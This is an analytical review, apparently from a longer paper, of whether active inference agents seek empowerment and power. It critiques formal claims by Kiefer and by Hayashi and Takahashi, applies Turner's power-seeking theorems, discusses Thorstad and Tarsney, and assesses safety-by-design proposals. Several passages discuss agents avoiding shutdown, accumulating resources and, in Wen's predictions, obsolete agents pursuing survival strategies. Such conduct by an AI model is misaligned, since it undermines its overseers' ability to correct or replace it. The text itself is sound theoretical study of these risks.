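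The equivalence can still hold approximately. With γ = 1, a difference in risk of 0.1 nats makes one policy only about 10 per cent more likely than another, so an agent whose policies have nearly equal risks behaves much as it would if the risks were exactly equal. With γ = 16, the same difference makes the policy about five times as likely. The special case therefore describes an indecisive agent with very weak preferences, in a world where its policies are about equally predictable.

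In one simulation in *Sophisticated Inference*, a rat could make 64 moves in a maze of 64 locations, some of which gave shocks. The researchers left it with little to prefer by removing its preference for the centre and its knowledge of where the shocks were. The rat avoided places it had already visited and covered nearly the whole maze, because new places offered novelty. When the researchers replaced expected free energy with a score that omitted novelty, the rat made one move, returned to its starting place and stayed there. Neither version of the rat looked for the location from which it could reach the most places, which is what an empowerment maximizer would have done.

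### Kiefer's free energy of empowerment

Kiefer works in the other direction. He starts from empowerment, rewrites it as a kind of free energy and looks for the familiar terms of G inside it. His starting point is

I(π; o) = H(π) − H(o|π)

Mutual information can be written as H(o) − H(o|π) or as H(π) − H(π|o). Kiefer's line takes its first term from one of these formulas and its second from the other, so it is not a formula for mutual information. He gives correct forms earlier in the same paper. The mixed line appears in both the February 2025 preprint and the version published in the journal *Entropy* that March.

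Three devices show the difference this makes. In each case, the agent presses all the device's buttons equally often and sees the resulting colour. All figures are in bits.

| Device | Policy entropy | Uncertainty of the colour given the button | Kiefer's expression | True mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, one for red and one for green | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A hundred buttons, all for red | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 | 0 |
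| Two buttons, either of which gives one of four colours at random | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The expression equals mutual information plus H(π) − H(o), so it is correct only when policies and outcomes have equal entropy. It is high for a panel of buttons that do nothing, and it can be negative, which mutual information never is.

Kiefer next reverses the sign and splits H(o|π) into the ambiguity plus H(s|π), the uncertainty of the final state under each policy. The exact split also subtracts H(s|o,π), the uncertainty about the state that remains after the observation. He then combines H(s|π) with the policy entropy, using the same mixed form again, and arrives at

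"free energy of empowerment" = ambiguity − I(π; s)

Kiefer concludes that the empowerment objective contains a drive for epistemic value, which reduces ambiguity, and a drive for control over states. But his formula can overstate an agent's empowerment over its observations. Suppose two buttons reliably control a lamp in another room, and the agent can view the lamp only through a screen that always shows grey. The screen has no ambiguity, because the agent can predict exactly what it will show, so the formula gives 0 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to 1 bit of empowerment. The agent's empowerment over its observations is 0, because neither button changes what the screen shows.

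The correct relation is

I(π; o) = I(π; s) − I(π; s|o)

The last term is the part of the agent's control over the hidden state that its observations do not reveal. Part of Kiefer's conclusion still holds after this correction. An agent that maximizes empowerment seeks to control hidden states and to get observations that show it the results. However, this is true of agents that maximize empowerment, whereas Kiefer's further conclusion, that active inference agents are "empowered", requires that an agent minimizing G seek to control hidden states.

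Kiefer has a separate argument for this. Without preferences, G reduces to minus the epistemic value, so minimizing it maximizes the mutual information between states and observations. An agent that chooses its actions also chooses how states will change, so Kiefer thinks it in effect picks states that maximize the mutual information between actions and observations, as an empowerment maximizer would.

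The trouble is that these are different parts of one total. Because a policy affects observations only through the states it leads to,

I(s; o) = I(π; o) + average epistemic value

The left-hand side is all the information that observations carry about states. One part of it comes from the agent's choice of policy, which is control. The other part is what the agent would still not know after choosing its policy, and this is what epistemic value measures. Suppose an agent chooses evenly between two buttons that affect a red and green lamp, and sees the lamp clearly:

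| How the lamp responds | Control | Average epistemic value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows the colour chosen | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Shows the wrong colour one time in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Shows a random colour | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With the total fixed, any gain in epistemic value reduces control by the same amount. This is why the coin device attracted a curious agent away from the button panel. Learning can still raise control later, as the cue in the T-maze did, but epistemic value and control are not the same when the agent chooses.

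In the journal version of his paper, Kiefer adds that he expects the preferences in active inference to produce significantly different behaviour from empowerment, because an agent that commits to a goal stops keeping its options open. He therefore doesn't claim that an active inference agent with a definite goal behaves like an empowerment maximizer.

### Universal agents and variational empowerment

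Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an ideally intelligent agent seeks power both as an end in itself and as a means to other goals, because improving its behaviour also maximizes its empowerment.

Their ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical model of reinforcement learning proposed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, updates the probability of each one as it gathers experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Self-AIXI is an approximation that learns to predict its own future actions instead of searching through all the possible ones. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, written ζ. A policy here, as in reinforcement learning, is a rule that gives action probabilities for each history.

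Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI that measures how far ζ is from the optimal policy π*. They then identify this term with part of *variational empowerment*, a quantity that engineers use because exact empowerment is hard to compute. Suppose the agent carries out a sequence of actions z and then has the history h′. A second model, q, tries to guess from h′ which actions the agent took. Variational empowerment measures how well it guesses:

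variational empowerment = I(z; h′) − E[KL(p(z|h′) ‖ q(z|h′))]

Here p(z|h′) is the correct probability of each action sequence given the result. The divergence can't be negative, so the whole quantity is an estimate that never exceeds the true mutual information. Training q reduces the divergence and so improves the estimate, but doesn't change the mutual information.

With two buttons that reliably turn a lamp red or green, the mutual information is 1 bit. A model that ignores the colour and assigns the buttons equal probability has a divergence of 1 bit, so the estimate is 0. As the model learns the wiring, the estimate rises to 1 bit, although the buttons work no better. If the panel is disconnected, the estimate cannot rise above 0 however much the model learns.

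In Hayashi and Takahashi's version, the divergence is the gap between the optimal policy π* and the agent's mixture ζ. They cite an earlier proof that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, treat this gap as shrinking to zero, and conclude that the agent maximizes empowerment. But if the gap vanishes, that only shows that the agent has learned to act optimally, which can involve giving up control.

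Suppose the reward in the hub building is in the closed room on the left. At the start, the agent's empowerment over one step is 1 bit. If ζ goes left half the time, its divergence from the optimal policy is also 1 bit, so the formula gives a variational empowerment of 0. As the agent learns to go left every time, the divergence falls to 0 and variational empowerment rises to its maximum of 1 bit. The agent then enters the closed room, where its real empowerment stays at 0.

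It is also doubtful that the two divergences are the same. The model q infers actions from their result, whereas ζ predicts actions before their results. Empowerment is also a maximum over all possible action probabilities, but Hayashi and Takahashi use the probabilities given by the optimal policy. If that policy always takes the same next action, the mutual information between the action and its result is zero, however many options the agent has.

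Their link to active inference has a similar weakness. Their free energy consists of a prediction error and a second term, which they show is variational empowerment with the sign reversed. Minimizing this free energy over q makes the agent's model more accurate, but it doesn't choose actions and isn't the same as minimizing G.

An appendix to the paper gives another reason for doubt. In it, Hayashi and Takahashi state that the added term doesn't change which policy is optimal, and that when the optimal policy is deterministic, the term can drop out of the agent's choice. Such a term may affect how the agent learns, but it can't make the fully trained agent seek power if the reward didn't already do so.

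They also argue informally, using an example in which an agent must choose between a region where it has many possible actions and one where it has few, with the same immediate reward in both. An agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, they write, while an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more control. An empowerment-seeking agent has that preference by definition, so the example can't show that AIXI or an active inference agent seeks empowerment. AIXI also plans for later rewards, so it may well prefer the region with more control, but for instrumental reasons.

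Hayashi (2025) states the conclusion more strongly in a forum post also titled *Universal AI maximizes variational empowerment*. He claims that reward maximizers unavoidably seek power, and that even an AI scientist whose only goal is to find the truth might try to secure more laboratory equipment and computing resources. The prediction about equipment may sometimes be right, because a curious agent has a reason to acquire a sensor that will keep giving it new information, as the camera example showed. But that reason comes from epistemic value and doesn't require the agent to value empowerment.

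The paper contains no experiments. It assumes, among other things, that computation is unlimited and that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. Neither the paper nor the forum post addresses the objection that closing the gap between ζ and π* leaves the mutual information unchanged.

### Looser versions of the claim

Some writing on AI alignment equates instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, with minimizing expected free energy (G). It argues that an agent with no fixed planning horizon can keep lowering its G by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. These abilities would help with many goals. But every active inference agent minimizes G whatever it does, even one that shuts itself in the left room because C favours it. Equating the two therefore makes instrumental convergence true of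 all such agents by definition, and gives no way to predict which of them will gather resources.

Hallgren (2023), in *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy*, equates gaining power with reducing uncertainty about the environment. He illustrates this with a chess program that assigns random values to positions. The program plays better when it searches more deeply, because it tends to reach positions with many moves available. It does so because the best of many random values is usually higher than the best of a few. With values drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best of four averages 1.03 and the best of ten averages 1.54.

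This is a good account of why options are useful to an agent that doesn't yet know which one it will want, and it supports the case for instrumental power-seeking under uncertainty. Hallgren's next step is weaker. He imagines a player, Alice, who can predict every future position because she can read the mind of her opponent, Bob. He treats her as having reached the limit of power, since no uncertainty remains. But Bob still chooses his own moves. A prisoner who knows the guards' timetable perfectly can predict each day without being able to change it. Similarly, the left room in the hub building is completely predictable but gives the agent no control.

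Hallgren presents the post as an intuition that could probably be formulated better. He suggests testing it on neural networks, for example by tracking how an agent's control over one square of a chessboard changes. A reader asked him to derive a simple case and to say whether escaping death would count as minimizing free energy. He didn't give a derivation, but said that escaping death would count for goals that require future action, which makes survival instrumental.

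Kapelko takes a different approach in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, where the loss is a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and a third term for goals that a system may develop during training. Kapelko attributes each of six common instrumental goals to empowerment alone, to either curiosity or empowerment, or to both together. For example, freedom from interference comes from empowerment alone, while self-improvement and better technology could come from either curiosity or empowerment.

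The exercise can't show that active inference produces these goals, because empowerment would account for several of them in any agent rewarded for empowerment. The abstract mentions empirical evidence, but the evidence for this part is Kapelko's own sorting of the six goals. The formula also defines the empowerment term as the mutual information itself and has the agent minimize the total, so with positive weights the agent would try to reduce its empowerment. Kapelko acknowledges that the definition of agency rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

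### Scoring one plan and scoring a range of plans

The attempted equivalences fail for the same reason. G(π) scores one policy on its own, so adding or removing other policies doesn't change it. Empowerment can't be calculated for a single policy because it compares the outcomes of different actions.

An active inference agent does consider its policies together when it turns their scores into probabilities. At γ = 1, its generalized free energy can be rearranged as

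F = KL(Q(o) ‖ C) + average ambiguity − H(π|o)

where Q(o) is the distribution of outcomes over all its policies. H(π|o) is the uncertainty about which policy the agent followed that remains after seeing the outcome. F is lower when this uncertainty is high, as it is when many policies lead to the same result. Empowerment is H(π) − H(π|o) at its maximum, so it counts the same uncertainty as a loss. The two objectives agree about policy entropy only when each policy has its own recognizable outcome, as in the original hub building.

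A designer can still make an active inference agent maximize empowerment by writing empowerment into its preferences. In the hub building, let C be proportional to exp(3E), where E is the one-step empowerment of each final place in bits. C then gives the hub a probability of 0.99, and the agent goes there and waits. Any reward maximizer would do the same if its reward were empowerment, so this shows only that active inference can represent the goal. The agent would also have to recalculate C every time its options changed. If someone locked the inner doors, for example, the hub's empowerment would fall to 0, but an agent with the old C would still go there.

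## Whether the power-seeking theorems apply to active inference agents

Expected free energy (G) doesn't generally reward an agent for having options, so an active inference agent usually goes where it has power only if its preferences lead it there. How often that happens depends on the range of preferences it might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied the same question for ideal reward maximizers in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and part of their argument also applies to active inference agents.

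### What Turner and colleagues proved

The power-seeking theorems are about agents in finite Markov decision processes. These have finitely many states and actions, the agent always sees its state, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function R gives every state a number. The agent adds up the rewards it collects, and a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule from states to actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields a higher expected discounted total.

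Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by

POWER(s) = ((1 − δ)/δ) E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as δ approaches 1.

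Suppose each place in the hub building has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a closed room can only collect that room's reward, so its POWER is 0.5. An agent in the hub can pick the best of four places, and the highest of four such rewards averages 0.8.

POWER and empowerment agree here, but they can differ. Turner and colleagues describe two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, only one of which lets the agent choose its intermediate and final states independently. POWER is higher in that state for most reward functions. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that empowerment and G also capture different components of power, and call for a framework to unite them.

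Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by using orbits. A reward function's *orbit* is the set of reward functions produced by permuting which state gets which reward in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative.

The proof relies on a symmetry in the environment. If swapping certain states in pairs turns every future available after going left into one available after going right, the same swap turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. So at most half of the reward functions in the orbit favour left. In the hub building, swapping the left room with the hub is enough, because "stay in the left room forever" becomes "wait in the hub forever". The proof also requires that the agent have no other way into either side of the building, which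 is true here.

A further result is that agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future tend not to end up in any particular place to stay when they can reach several. Designers often model shutdown as an absorbing state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that farsighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

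Even optimal agents don't always tend to choose the move that leads to more POWER. In one small environment with random rewards, one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions and is a detour for the rest.

### Agents that don't choose optimally

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They consider any rule that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of choosing an outcome from a set A or a set B. The rule is *retargetable* from A to B, with multiplicity n, if there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

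1. Whenever a parameter makes A more likely than B, each permutation of it makes B more likely than A.
2. The permuted parameters are ones the agent could have.
3. Different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different members of the orbit that favour A.

Every member of the orbit that favours A then has n partners that favour B. At least n times as many members favour B as favour A, so B is at least as likely as A in at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit.

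Their example reduces the video game Pac-Man to three endings: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. An agent that maximizes utility avoids the ghost in four of them, and an agent that minimizes utility also avoids it in four. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that pick at random among good enough options, and for Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose each option with probability proportional to exp(expected utility / temperature). An agent that always runs into the ghost isn't retargetable, because changing its utilities doesn't change what it does.

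Retargetability also requires competence. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can direct it to an outcome outside that room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will be more retargetable, and hence more inclined to seek power.

### Permuting the preference prior

Both papers state their results for reward or utility functions. Neither proves that the results extend to a preference prior C, so that extension is an inference from their definitions. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* instead sorts instrumental goals by hand, and acknowledges that there is no precise list of them.

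Suppose C gives the five endings in the hub building probabilities of 0.4, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, in any of the 120 possible orders. Each plan leads to one ending with certainty, so its G is −ln C of that ending. Going left has the lowest G only when the left room has probability 0.4, which happens in 24 orders. In the other 96, or 4/5 of the orbit, the best plan begins by going right. This matches the guarantee for n = 4, because the left room can swap with any of the four endings on the right.

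The agent can sample policies with precision γ instead of always taking the best one, as in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (2020). In this building, a policy's weight exp(−γG) equals C raised to the power γ. This is the Boltzmann rule with ln C as the utility and 1/γ as the temperature, so Turner and Tadepalli's result covers it. At γ = 4, the agent goes left 85 per cent of the time when the left room has the 0.4, and is more likely to go right in the other 96 orders. At γ = 1, it is more likely to go right in all 120 orders, because the policies that lead right together have more weight than going left.

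The fraction depends on how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that plans one step ahead compares only the left room and the hub, so going right is best in half of the orbit. With two steps, going right is best in 4/5 of the orbit, and ten more rooms off the hub would raise this to 14/15. Planning further ahead therefore strengthens the tendency in active inference agents, as competence does in Montezuma's Revenge.

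These are still tendencies across preferences, and they don't mean that an agent values the hub.

### When outcomes are uncertain

If plans have uncertain results, the risk term is no longer an expected utility, because it also depends on the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem covers only agents whose choices depend on the expected utilities of their options, so it doesn't cover this agent.

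The definition of retargetability doesn't mention expected utility, however, and risk has the symmetry it needs. Let φ be a swap of outcomes, applied to both the predictions and the preferences. Then

KL(φQ ‖ φC) = KL(Q ‖ C)

because the sum contains the same terms in a different order.

The theorem applies to an agent that scores complete plans by risk alone, provided the designer could have chosen any probability distribution as the prior C. Suppose one plan goes left and several go right, and φ swaps the left plan's predicted outcomes with those of one right-hand plan, leaving all other outcomes unchanged. If the agent is more likely to go left than right under C, then under φC it is as likely to choose that right-hand plan as it was to go left under C, so it is now more likely to go right. This meets the first condition. The second holds because permuting a probability distribution gives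 another one, which the designer could also have chosen. The third holds because each swap makes a different right-hand plan more likely than all the other plans combined, so no two swaps can produce the same prior. The theorem's n is the number of such swaps.

Irregular randomness reduces n. Suppose the door to room 1 jams half the time and leaves the agent in the hub. The left room can still swap with room 2 or room 3. It cannot swap with the hub or room 1, because the plan to try the faulty door would then become one that ends in the left room half the time, and no such plan exists. With only two swaps left, the guarantee falls from 4/5 to 2/3, although going right is still best in 96 of the 120 orders with the C above.

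With flatter preferences, the agent prefers the faulty door, as it did when all preferences were equal. If C contains 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, trying that door has the lowest G in all 120 orderings of those values. The agent then always favours the side with more options, but only because the door is faulty.

### A planner that can reverse the result

The argument above assumes that the agent scores complete plans. A recursive planner instead averages G over the actions it expects to take later, and the conclusion can fail for this agent even when the result of every action is certain.

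Let C contain 0.25, 0.245, 0.235, 0.23 and 0.04, and let the precision be 1. Suppose the left room has the 0.23, so its G is 1.47. Three endings on the right are slightly better, but the agent expects to choose the ending with 0.04 about one time in twenty, which raises the average G on the right to 1.51. The agent therefore favours going left. The same happens whenever the left room has any of the four larger values, so the agent is more likely to go left in 96 of the 120 orders, the exact reverse of the usual tendency.

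Turner and Tadepalli's result doesn't apply because this agent's choice depends on the order of its decisions as well as on where its plans end. Going left commits it to a good ending, whereas going right leaves it a chance to make a mistake. As precision rises, the agent expects to choose better, and at unlimited precision going right again wins in 96 orders. Making a recursive planner more decisive in this way also brings it closer to the agents in the power-seeking theorems.

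### Sensors and information that break the symmetry

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent can see its state. An active inference agent often can't, and its preferences usually concern observations. Extra options then affect how often going right is best only if the agent can tell them apart. If the three rooms off the hub look the same, the agent can only have preferences over seeing the left room, the hub or a room off the hub, and going right is best in 2/3 of the orbit. If the hub also looks like those three rooms, the fraction falls to 1/2.

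Noise can break the symmetry in another way. If the agent sees clearly on the left but poorly on the right, plans that go right have more ambiguity, and permuting C doesn't move that ambiguity to plans that go left.

Information that the agent wants regardless of its preferences has a similar effect. *Scaling active inference* (2019) calls the preference part of a policy's value extrinsic and the information part intrinsic. Permuting C changes only the extrinsic part. Suppose every place has a display, and C is indifferent to what the displays show. The agent knows what all of them will show except the one in the left room. With the original C of 0.4, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, the result depends on how much that display would tell it:

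| Equally likely messages on the left display | Epistemic value of going left | Orders in which left has the lowest G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 24 of 120 |
| 2 | 0.69 nats | 48 of 120 |
| 4 | 1.39 nats | 96 of 120 |
| 8 | 2.08 nats | 120 of 120 |

In the last row, no rearrangement of these preferences can make the agent go right. It behaves like the Pac-Man agent that always runs into the ghost. If the unknown display were at the hub instead, the agent would be drawn towards the options there, whatever it preferred. Curiosity can therefore strengthen or weaken the tendency to seek power, depending on where there is something to learn, and the effect ends once the agent has read the message.

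A fixed prior over policies, which represents habit, can also override C. If the prior gives the plan to go left a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other plans, an agent with γ = 1 goes left at least 97 per cent of the time in every order.

### What counts as a separate outcome

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this kind don't support the fear that AI agents will disempower humanity. One of his objections is that the count depends on how a modeller divides up the world. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

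Thorstad sees two possible replies for defenders of the theorem. They can accept the result, in which case designers have an easy way to contain their agents. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them alike. But then the number of states shouldn't have mattered in the original argument that agents avoid shutdown, and that argument loses its support.

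This objection is stronger for an active inference agent, because its preferences have to add up to 1. Suppose ten connected cells replace the left room in the hub building. There are now 14 endings, ten of them on the left, so left is best in 5/7 of the orbit. But a designer who gave each of the original five endings 0.2 might keep 0.2 for the left side and divide it among the cells. Each cell then has a probability of 0.02 and a G of 3.91, compared with 1.61 for each ending on the right, so adding options on the left has made the best plan there worse. Someone has to decide how to divide the probability before counting the orbit, and the theorems don't cover that decision.

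### Whether real preferences are typical of an orbit

Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by permuting its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would increase the number of permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit any.

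Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that some members of an orbit may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli add that a useful general agent has to be retargetable, since people want to give it many different tasks.

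The objection is strongest when a designer writes C by hand. A designer who gives the left room a probability of 0.99 gets a robot that goes left, so the figure of 4/5 for the orbit isn't the chance that a particular robot goes right. But designers' choices can also make the tendency stronger than the count suggests. If they put nearly all the probability on one goal, such as a delivered parcel, being switched off before the delivery is almost as bad as any other failure. This holds for any goal except being switched off.

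An agent's learned preferences aren't random members of an orbit either. An agent that comes to prefer what it is used to will favour the left room or the hub, depending on where it grew up. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár consider trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Thorstad counts their result among the theorems that build on Turner and colleagues' model, and he expects many of his objections to extend to these later results.

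For a learned C, whether the counting argument applies depends largely on which preferences training leaves open. If training settles how much the agent likes the left room and the hub but not how it ranks rooms 1, 2 and 3, swapping values among those rooms never changes whether left or right is best. The argument applies only if training leaves open how the left room compares with rooms on the right, for example because the agent saw neither the left room nor room 2 in training.

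### From useful power to pursued power

Thorstad also separates two claims that writers on instrumental convergence often conflate. *Goal realization* is the claim that certain things, such as money or survival, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

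For an active inference agent, the size of this gap depends on C. If C assigns very low probability to outcomes in which people are harmed, the penalty in G can outweigh what the agent would gain from more resources. If C covers only whether the parcel arrives, harm to people carries no penalty, and only the limits of the agent's goal restrain it. The bank-robbery example is therefore a weaker objection when the agent has a single narrow goal.

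Thorstad's reasons for expecting AI systems to have better values also depend on the kind of system. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of how it would act. This evidence also doesn't extend to an active inference agent with a few dozen states and a handwritten C, because such an agent has learned nothing about morality from human text.

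His complaint that Turner and colleagues prove the wrong premise applies to both kinds of agent. Avoiding shutdown matters if an agent is already doing something dangerous, but avoiding it doesn't show that the agent will try to take over. The hub example has the same limitation, since it shows only that most priors send the agent right.

J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" questions whether keeping options open would require taking power from people. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve options, but he argues that disempowering humans could remove some of those options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He adds that a bias towards keeping options is not a bias towards making them as secure as possible. Both points hold for active inference agents, the second more strongly, because an agent with moderate preferences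 can prefer a less reliable supply to a more reliable one.

### Ranking options by power

Christian Tarsney partially defends the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He uses decision trees that end in final outcomes, so the agent needn't add up rewards over time, though he does assume that it maximizes expected utility. In his simplest sense of power, one position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, plus others. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, and is practically certain to if the larger set of distributions extends beyond the smaller one in every direction.

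For a risk minimizer, the first of these results holds only in a weaker form, and the second can fail. Extra plans can't raise the lowest G available, so an agent that always takes its best complete plan never does worse by having them, but it may not do better either. If an agent prefers red and green equally and can already set the lamp with a fair coin, its G is 0. Complete control of the lamp would not lower its G, although every utility maximizer with a favourite colour would want that control.

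Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are five outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/4. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/7, leaving each of the others with probability 1/7. An agent that wants to avoid one terrible outcome prefers the first position, and an agent that wants one excellent outcome prefers the second.

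Which position has the lower risk term also depends on C. If C assigns 0.01 to one outcome and divides the rest equally, the lowest available risk is 0.01 nats in the first position and 0.38 in the second. If C assigns 0.96 to one outcome and 0.01 to each of the others, the lowest risk is 2.08 nats in the first and 1.17 in the second. Without some knowledge of C, we can't tell which position an active inference agent would treat as more powerful.

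This limit matters less when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney argues that absolute or nearly absolute power would tempt most utility maximizers, unless they already expect to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. He expects the theory to predict less in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much control.

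An active inference agent can never gain more from absolute power than the G it faces without that power, because risk and ambiguity can't be negative. For an agent with C(warm) = 0.99 and heating that works 90 per cent of the time, that limit is 0.144 nats per step, which is little reason to take a serious gamble. But G adds up over the planning horizon, so if the agent plans for a thousand such steps, the limit rises to 144 nats, more than enough to outweigh most other preferences in C.

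## Whether active inference agents are safer by design

Several researchers argue that the structure of active inference makes its agents safer than other AI systems. An agent might be safer because it has less motive to gain power, because people can detect the motive, or because something limits its ability to act on that motive. Most of the arguments concern detection and limits.

### Who makes the claim

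Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, propose a network of many active inference agents that share parts of their models with each other and with people. All the authors list an affiliation with the research lab of VERSES, which develops active inference systems. They contrast their agents with current "black boxes", and say that an auditor could query an agent's explicit model and trace its inferences. They also write that biased data will produce unfair systems whatever the technology, and that a network of this kind needs safeguards against abuses of power, so they expect society to need new policies, regulations and ethical norms.

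Leventov and plex (2022) relay the argument about interpretable beliefs to alignment researchers in *Free Energy Principle*, an AI Alignment Forum entry. They add that building networks of collective intelligence could solve the alignment problem.

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) makes the boldest claim about safety by design. In Wen's design, a large language model does the reasoning, and each agent writes its beliefs, predictions and preferences as sentences. He gives three grounds for safety: people can read beliefs and preferences separately, agents limit their own computation, and the system consists of modules that check one another. He also says the drive to minimize surprise makes agents cautious and responsive to correction.

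Yet Wen expects these agents to seek resources and preserve themselves. He predicts that they will ration their computing, form coalitions to share knowledge and build reputations that help them bargain for resources. He recommends watching for survival strategies in obsolete agents about to be phased out. By "inherently safer" he therefore means that the design would keep such behaviour visible and within bounds rather than eliminate it.

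Wen calls his work conceptual and its predictions hypothetical. He proposes experiments on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, to measure whether agents respond to human feedback mid-task and keep their original constraints under pressure. The paper reports no results. The later T-maze study by Wilson and colleagues doesn't test the framework, because their agent's beliefs are probabilities that the researchers set by hand, not sentences from a language model.

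Wilson and colleagues argue that people should govern highly capable agents by shaping the agents' preferences. They declare no competing interests. Two of the colleagues, Friston and Mahault Albarracin, also signed the VERSES paper, but here they list only academic affiliations.

### Beliefs and preferences that people can inspect

In the standard model, an auditor can look up what the agent believes, what it prefers and how it scored each plan. Wilson and colleagues say this lets an observer reconstruct why the agent acted, which is much harder with a neural network that turns inputs directly into actions.

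An auditor who reads only the preference prior C would miss most instrumental motives, because they also depend on the agent's beliefs and planning horizon. A delivery robot may have a reason to collect spare batteries even if its C covers only the parcel. To find that motive, the auditor has to compare the expected free energy (G) of plans with and without the batteries. An explicit model makes this comparison possible, but the auditor needs to know which of perhaps billions of plans to compare.

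Proponents also disagree about how readable the standard model is. Wen says that in complex environments its tables of numbers are opaque, and that preferences written this way are no more transparent than a neural network's weights. Wilson and colleagues suggest that designers can build models in which each variable stands for one recognizable thing. Both can be right, because a model of a maze with four observations is easy to read, while a system that learns thousands of hidden states may have no names for them.

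Wen's sentences stating preferences are easier to read than C but may be less reliable. In the standard model, the agent calculates G from C itself, so an auditor who reads C sees the preferences the agent uses. A language model's statement of its preferences may not match whatever produces its behaviour. Wen warns that a model trained on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, might learn to sound safe without acting safely. He also lists the transparency of natural language as an open problem for his own framework.

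Inspecting an agent can help people detect a motive to gain power, but it doesn't weaken that motive. Inspection prevents harm only if someone understands what they see and can still intervene.

### Limits on computation

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes a way for engineers to trade accuracy against the amount of computation separately in each part of an agent's model. Wen wants agents to limit themselves too. In his example, an agent puts a puzzle aside after 15 minutes and a million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

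A fixed budget limits the effects of a motive to gain power, because an agent that considers fewer plans will find fewer ways to gain power. But a crude approximation can also cause an agent to overlook the harm a plan would do.

An agent that can influence its budget has a new reason to seek resources. Suppose C assigns "puzzle solved" a probability of 0.99. With a million tokens, the agent expects to solve the puzzle half the time, so the risk is 1.61 nats. With two million, it expects to succeed nine times in ten, and the risk falls to 0.14. The agent would therefore give up almost 1.5 nats elsewhere to get the extra tokens. An agent in the standard model has no such motive, so the feature that Wen offers as a safeguard also helps to explain the bargaining over resources that he predicts.

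### Separate modules

Wen arranges his agents in a hierarchy. Each has a *Markov blanket*, the set of variables through which a system and its surroundings influence each other. He says that a lower agent's errors can't spread past its blanket unless a higher agent approves. He also says that several agents can check an important decision, and that preferences pass down from people at the top.

The protection comes from the approval rule, not from the Markov blanket itself. Friston and colleagues describe such boundaries as channels as well as barriers, and a harmful request can pass through a channel. Engineers could impose the same rule on agents that maximize reward.

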